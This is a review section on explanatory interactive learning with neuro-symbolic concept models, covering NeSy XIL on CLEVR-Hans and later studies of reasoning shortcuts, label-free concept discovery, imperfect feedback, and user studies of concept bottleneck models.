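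The most serious challenge to the 2021 results comes from Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML with Stammer and Kersting among its authors. Their models take concepts from Neural Concept Binder, which discovers them without attribute labels. During training, one network selects a few concepts that support the correct class, another selects misleading ones, and a verifier learns to predict the class from the selected concepts alone. They compared this system with a linear and a nonlinear classifier that use all the concepts. After training only on confounded images, with no feedback on explanations, the three models scored as follows on clean test images:

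| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| Nonlinear classifier | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 94.2% | 92.2% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, all three score far above the 81.7% that the 2021 model reached without feedback, and two score above NeSy XIL's 91.3%. The nonlinear classifier raises particular doubt about the 2021 result because it appears to be a set transformer much like the 2021 reasoning module. If different concepts and ordinary training are enough to reach 95.0%, feedback may have been compensating for a baseline that could have been better. Learning rates may also have contributed, since Turan and colleagues report using 0.001 for their set transformer, and Stammer and colleagues used that rate only in the runs with feedback.

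However, Turan and colleagues did not run NeSy XIL themselves, and their training set seems to differ from the original. They give 1% of it as 105 images, which implies a total of about 10,500, whereas CLEVR-Hans3 has 9,000 training images and CLEVR-Hans7 has 21,000. The advantage also disappears on CLEVR-Hans7, where their best score of 92.2% is close to the uncorrected 2021 model's 91.0% and below NeSy XIL's 95.0%.

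Turan and colleagues also tested a different remedy, adding a few clean images to the training data. With 105 clean images, Neural Concept Verifier's score rose from 94.2% to 97.1% on CLEVR-Hans3 and from 92.2% to 94.7% on CLEVR-Hans7, while the linear classifier's score hardly changed. If someone can obtain a hundred clean images, adding them may be easier than correcting explanations, but it requires knowing which images are clean.

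Vision-language models could in principle look at some examples and state a class rule directly. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, tried this with Qwen-7B, a small model of this type, on a three-rule version of CLEVR-Hans. It scored 51.6% on the test images when it predicted the answers directly. The score rose to 81.9% when the model instead proposed facts about the images and the general form of a rule, and a logic program searched for the actual rule. NEUMANN, an earlier neuro-symbolic system, reached 97.4% in their comparison, but only 68.2% without pretraining. Peng and colleagues gave their system a few example images and did no further training, so its score is not comparable with those of classifiers trained on thousands of images. Qwen-7B is also far weaker than the leading vision-language models of 2026, so its score doesn't show how well one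 of those would do.

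## What the method assumes, and how later work tested it

NeSy XIL worked in 2021 under favorable conditions. The concept module had learned its attributes from labels, the simulated user had access to the class rules, and gray, the main confounder, had its own entry in the table. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting also assumed that training a network to give better explanations would make it reason better. Later work, some of it from the same group, examines each of these conditions.

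### Concepts with the wrong meaning

A correction such as "gray never matters" helps only if the entry called "gray" records gray, and class labels alone don't guarantee that. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its network learns both concepts from dashcam images, but the training labels give only the correct action, "stop" or "go". Suppose the "red light" output switches on for both red lights and pedestrians, while the "pedestrian" output never switches on. The car still stops every time it should. But if a new rule lets it keep driving in an emergency when no pedestrian is in the road, it will keep driving even when there is a pedestrian in the road.

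This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a neuro-symbolic model predicts the right labels from concepts that don't mean what people take them to mean. The model applies the right rule to wrong entries in the table, whereas in CLEVR-Hans the table was nearly always right and the reasoning module relied on the wrong entry. Accuracy on familiar images stays high in both cases.

Correcting the reasoning module cannot remove a reasoning shortcut, because the correction changes only how the module uses the concept entries, not what activates them. Suppose a concept module for CLEVR-Hans3 learned from class labels alone and came to use "gray" for blue objects and "blue" for gray ones. The set transformer would learn to use the swapped entries without losing accuracy. If a user then ruled out "gray", the model could no longer use the color blue, which class 3 requires, but could still use the confounding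 color gray.

The 2021 model largely avoided this danger because its concept module had learned from attribute labels. Marconato and colleagues locate the problem in models whose concepts lack this direct supervision. The objection therefore does not undermine the 2021 results, but it limits where the method can be used, since photographs rarely come with labels for every object. Marconato and colleagues review many remedies, including training on several tasks at once and making the model reconstruct its input, but conclude that finding an effective remedy that does not require extensive labeling is still an open problem.

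### Learning concepts with fewer labels

In *Interactive Disentanglement* (CVPR 2022), Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021) trained models called interactive Concept Swapping Networks using pairs of images instead of attribute labels. Someone has to state which kind of attribute the two images share, such as color, but not its value, such as blue.

An encoder first compresses each image, and a small network for each kind of attribute extracts a vector φ from the result. The model compares φ with a set of learned vectors of the same length Q, the prototype slots p₁ to p_K, and converts the similarities into weights in two steps:

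$$s_k = \mathrm{softmax}_k\left(\frac{\varphi \cdot p_k}{\sqrt{Q}}\right), \qquad \Pi_k = \mathrm{softmax}_k\left(\frac{s_k}{\tau}\right)$$

During training, τ falls, so almost all the weight ends up on the most similar slot. A decoder then redraws the image from the weights alone. If two images share a color, the model swaps their color weights before redrawing them. Both redrawn images can be accurate only if the color weights contain nothing specific to one image, so training pushes different shades of blue into the same slot.

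The test images each showed a single flat shape in one of 32 combinations of shape, color and size. A decision tree identified the combination from the weights with 99.92% accuracy. Its accuracy was 97.28% with a variational autoencoder, a standard compression network, trained on the same pairs. Yet in two runs, circles and pentagons shared a slot. A simulated user assigned the pentagons to an empty slot and ruled out slots that were rarely active, and accuracy rose to 100%. A near-perfect score can therefore hide a shared slot. Before the repair, the decision tree could apparently tell circles from pentagons by small differences in the weights, which a person looking only at the most active slot would miss.

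These corrections change the concepts themselves, which the 2021 experiments did not try. But they required labels, because the user had to pick out every pentagon in the training set.

*Neural Concept Binder* (NeurIPS 2024) needs no pairs. It learns by reconstructing unlabeled images with SysBinder, an extension of slot attention that divides each slot into blocks, so that one block can specialize in color and another in shape. A clustering algorithm then groups similar block contents, and each cluster becomes a numbered concept. For each block of a new object, the model finds the closest stored example and assigns that example's concept number. This reduces the object's description from 2,048 values to at most 16 concept numbers. A decision tree trained on the concept numbers of only 20 objects recognized CLEVR attributes with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 79.1% when trained on the full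 descriptions.

The clusters have no names, so a person looks at sample objects to decide what they have in common. The person can merge two clusters that both contain purple objects, delete a cluster that mixes unrelated things, or add a new one. Not every cluster corresponds to a word. In one model, a cluster covered red objects and some gray ones, so deleting it to remove gray would also discard information about red. The method replaces labeling with inspection, and its authors expect that its concepts will always need some further alignment before use.

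### Corrections that are wrong or never made

*Neural Concept Binder* also includes a test of imperfect feedback that uses Sudoku puzzles with pictures of objects in place of digits. For example, all the pictures that stand for 1 might show yellow spheres. A solver learns the code from one to ten example pictures per digit, and a single misread cell can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The researchers revised the concepts in two ways. In one, GPT-4 listed the attributes of sample objects from each cluster. The procedure deleted clusters whose objects had no attribute in common and merged clusters that shared one. In the other, a simulated human with access to the true attributes chose which clusters to delete. These are the shares of puzzles solved when all four attributes could matter:

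| Concepts | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not revised | 0.0% | 12.4% | 26.6% | 38.2% |
| Revised by GPT-4 | 1.1% | 16.2% | 21.8% | 27.8% |
| Revised by simulated human | 3.2% | 36.2% | 44.8% | 49.0% |

GPT-4's revisions helped a little with one or three examples and did harm with five or ten. *Neural Concept Binder* attributes the harm to inconsistent descriptions, which led to the loss of useful clusters. The effect probably reverses because a solver with few examples benefits when noisy clusters disappear, while one with ten can learn to ignore them and only loses information. The averages come from three training runs with standard deviations of up to 37 points, so the exact differences mean little. A newer model than GPT-4 might also describe the objects more consistently.

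Friedrich and colleagues tested bad feedback on six XIL methods that use masks. On Decoy MNIST, where an uncorrected network scored 78.9%, they compared correct masks with incomplete and arbitrary ones. Four of the methods show the range of outcomes, among them a penalty by Shao and colleagues that uses second derivatives. The figures are changes in test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
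|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Counterexamples of Teso and Kersting | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |
| Penalty of Rieger and colleagues | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| Penalty of Shao and colleagues | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |

The gradient penalty, which NeSy XIL uses for its global rule, did almost as well with incomplete masks as with correct ones, and a few dozen masks were enough. Rieger and colleagues' penalty helped just as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, so its benefit here can hardly come from the user's knowledge.

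These results may not carry over to rules. A person who draws masks one by one can get some wrong and others right, but a global rule is efficient because it applies to every image, so a mistake in it does more harm.

None of these experiments involved real users. In 2018, Teso and Kersting had asked 17 students to watch a model learn, with and without explanations. Without explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the correct rule. When the students saw explanations that never settled on the right features, the figure fell to 12%. Explanations can make people suspicious of a bad model, but the students did not have to correct it.

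Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* A concept bottleneck model, like the 2021 classifier, first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The 705 participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model was right on eight of each person's ten items. Some participants received no help, some saw the model's predicted label, others also saw its six concepts, and others could switch the concepts on or off and watch the prediction change.

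| Support | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Adjustable concepts had no significant advantage over the label alone in either study. About a third of the people who could adjust concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone, although those who remained may simply have been more motivated. Excluding them made no difference for emails, whose concepts, such as "time pressure", are more subjective.

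Participants mostly changed the right concepts. They adjusted 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. Still, they left two thirds of the errors uncorrected, even with just six concepts on the screen. Their task was also easier than the one in NeSy XIL. A person can check a single photograph for a striped chest, but has to compare many images to discover that the large cubes in a class are always gray. The participants corrected single predictions and did not retrain the model, so the study does not test whether people can find a confounder and state a rule against it.

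### Confounders without a name

The 2021 table covers only the attributes and positions of CLEVR objects, so it could not represent the source tag on the horse photographs. If the tag affected a prediction, it would do so through an entry named for something else, and the explanation would not show the tag's influence.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, offer a much larger vocabulary. One such model, CLIP, can score how well an image matches any phrase, and researchers use these scores in place of human concept labels. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of concept bottleneck model built this way against experts' labels on three datasets. The machine-made labels could differ considerably from the experts' labels, even when experts had written the descriptions.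 The models also often predicted the right class from poor concepts.

One defect they measure is leakage, which matters especially for corrections. A concept leaks if it carries information that helps predict the class but isn't part of the concept's meaning. They illustrate this with a model that classifies celebrities as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". By the same logic, the confounder could stay active after a user forbids "gray" if "cube" or "metal" also carries information about color.

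A partial remedy comes from Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, who ask experts to label a small sample and spread those labels to similar images. A vision-language model turns each image into a vector z, and the similarity of two images is

$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

Here α sets the scale and ρ sets how quickly similarity declines with distance. If an image lies close to several that experts labeled "red", the method, a Gaussian process, gives "red" a high probability. If it lies far from all labeled images, the estimate is uncertain, which helps decide which concepts the experts should label next. With labels for as little as 1% of the images, the concepts were more accurate than those based on a vision-language model alone. Someone still has to list the concepts beforehand, so the list may omit an unsuspected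 confounder.

The 2021 table also describes separate objects, while most concept bottleneck models for photographs describe the image as a whole. In *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), a NeurIPS paper, David Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues added descriptions of individual objects to such a model. A detector proposes boxes around objects, a CLIP-based method describes each box and the whole image with words from a general vocabulary, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the combined descriptions. They tested it on COCOLogic, a set of photographs with ten classes defined by logical rules about objects, such as "Pair of Pets". Accuracy rose from 58.8% with whole-image concepts alone to 68.8% with object concepts added. The whole-image model reached only 60.0% when allowed as many active concepts as the object model, so the gain did not come only from longer descriptions.

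The best result used a detector trained on the object categories of COCO, the photo collection from which the class rules are built. With a general-purpose detector, accuracy was 62.4%. If the model combines the descriptions of objects by adding them up or taking the maximum, a user can no longer tell which object a concept belongs to. "Large", "cube" and "gray" could come from three different objects, so the user could not state a correction about the color of the large cube. Listing the objects separately avoids this but lowers accuracy somewhat. The main experiments measure accuracy and do not test whether a user can remove a confounder. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* acknowledges that its concepts do not solve the problems of poor alignment and shortcuts.

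A teacher could instead add missing words during training. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, built a system that learns types of toy truck through dialogue, without knowing at the start which types exist. When it gives a wrong answer, it can point to the part it relied on. The teacher may reply "this is not a dumper", which becomes a negative example, or state a rule such as "dump trucks have dumpers", which can introduce a new concept. With the same number of examples, learners that explained their answers did better than those that did not, especially if they were initially poor at recognizing parts. However, the dialogue ends as soon as the system names the right truck, so the teacher never asks about a right answer given for a wrong reason, the case XIL was designed for.

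### Changing the explanation and changing the reasoning

NeSy XIL trains a network to produce a different explanation, but the network could in principle satisfy the penalty while still relying on the confounder in a way the explanation doesn't capture. Friedrich and colleagues tested for this by checking corrected networks with explanation methods not used in the correction. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty of Ross and colleagues reduced the explanation's activation at the corner squares from 23.1% to 0.0% when measured by the gradients it penalizes, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured by LIME, an independent method.

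The model therefore appears to rely less on the squares when measured with the explanation method it was trained on than with another. But its test accuracy of 98.8% matched that of a network trained on images without squares, so some of the remaining activation may be an error in LIME. On skin cancer images, the same penalty halved the activation at the confounder, again measured with the explanation method used in training, but didn't improve accuracy. It also revealed that the network used dark image corners, another possible confounder that nobody had marked.

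A more direct remedy is to remove the unwanted concept from the classifier's input. *Neural Concept Binder* compares this with the 2021 loss on a simplified CLEVR-Hans3, in which one object defines each class and gray is still the confounder for class 1. A set transformer trained on the discovered concepts scored 99.22% on confounded validation images and 79.29% on clean test images. The same kind of model scored above 95% when there was no confounder, so it could learn the task.

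The researchers first penalized the classifier's use of the gray concepts, as in the 2021 paper, and accuracy on the clean images improved considerably. They then set the gray concepts to zero for every object and retrained the classifier, which improved accuracy even more. The second approach needs no explanation method and no weight to balance two losses. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from one model on an easier task than the original.

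Switching a concept off leaves the same kind of loophole as the 2021 gradient penalty, because a classifier can still recognize a gray cube by its lack of any other color. It also removes the concept for every class, including any it might help identify, whereas the penalty can apply to a single class or image. But if a confounder is irrelevant throughout the task, the experiment gives some reason to try removing it before penalizing explanations.

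### Reception and Stammer's later views

Much of the work that builds directly on NeSy XIL comes from Darmstadt, including both methods for learning concepts with fewer labels. For an outside view, an anonymous, undated reviewer of another paper for the Neurosymbolic AI Journal recommends "Right for the Right Concept" as particularly relevant earlier work on correcting models through explanations and rules. The reviewer also warns that leakage and reasoning shortcuts can keep a user's corrections from having their intended effect. This warning is about the paper under review, but it applies equally to NeSy XIL when the concepts lack labels.

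Some of this criticism comes from a collaborator of Kersting and Stammer. Stefano Teso, who introduced XIL with Kersting, also co-wrote the overview of reasoning shortcuts and both papers by Debole and colleagues. With Stammer and others, he wrote *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), which presents explanations as a way for users to control a model as well as understand it.

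Stammer, now at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, still holds the position behind the 2021 paper. On a personal website, Stammer argues that AI systems should explain their decisions to people in "verifiable, concept-level statements" and that this communication should run both ways. More recently, Stammer has emphasized compositionality, the building of complex ideas from simpler parts. On the institute's website, Stammer asks which parts suit a given reasoning task and how a model should combine them. The candidates include concepts, objects, relations, programs and logical propositions. Stammer sees compositionality as a way to make models understandable without limiting what they can express.
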